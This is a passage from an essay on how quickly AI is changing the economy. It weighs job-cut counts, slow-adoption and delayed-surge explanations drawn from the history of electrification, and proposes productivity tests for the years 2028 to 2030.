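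The rate has increased recently. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such job cuts in the first half of 2026, or about 17,000 a month. Both counts rely on companies' own explanations. A manager may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales because that sounds better to investors. A firm that stops hiring junior staff because AI does their work lays nobody off, so it appears in neither count. A better test would compare hiring in occupations where AI performs well with hiring in similar occupations where it doesn't.

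### Slow spread or a delayed surge

The models of late 2026 can solve famous mathematical problems, yet their effect on national productivity is hard to find. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered one explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products adopted across society. Adoption happens only as fast as people and institutions change. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it, train staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model does not shorten most of that work, and caution is sensible where errors can kill people.

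They also argue that ability is different from power, the capacity to change the world. Modern people can do far more than people could 10,000 years ago with about the same brains, because of knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI system that can design a bridge would still need somebody to give it money, permission and workers to build one. On this view, even a very intelligent system would change the economy over decades, and people would keep much of the control.

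Other economists agree that the effects are slow to start but expect a surge later. The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but factories became much more productive only in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

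Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electricity too, so the precedent can't settle the matter. The main question is whether AI can do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but a capable agent might rewrite a firm's software, train its staff and prepare its applications to regulators. That could make the delay much shorter than forty years, though a more capable agent will help less if the slow steps are mainly about trust, law and responsibility.

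Another possible explanation is that AI is still not good enough at ordinary work. Even the best models fail more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in the example above, success rates below 25% have no economic value. A firm could test this by giving some teams a much better model and changing nothing else. Their output would jump if AI's ability was the main limit, and hardly change if the limit was somewhere in the organisation or outside it.

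New companies can help separate the other two explanations, because they have no old departments to reorganise but face the same laws and cautious customers as established ones. If new insurers or law firms designed around AI soon produce several times as much per worker as established ones, the delay comes mostly from reorganisation, and a surge is likely as they grow and others copy them. If licensing, liability and the need to win clients' trust hold them back, Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits better.

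Mathematics may show what happens when those barriers are low. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reports that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. Mathematicians don't need a licence to use a model, a wrong proof injures nobody, and a computer can often check the result. If adoption is also quick in accounting or software testing, where mistakes are fairly easy to catch, but remains slow in medicine, the difficulty of checking work and the harm from errors probably explain much of the delay.

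An assessor could set a threshold for the whole economy now. American output per hour has grown by an average of about 2% a year since the Second World War. Average growth above 3% from 2028 to 2030 would suggest a surge due to AI, provided that the gains were largest in the industries that use AI most and did not come mainly from selling chips and building data centres. Average growth near 2%, while the Remote Labor Index rose above 80%, would suggest that AI was spreading slowly. If productivity and the index both stalled, the models probably weren't good enough.
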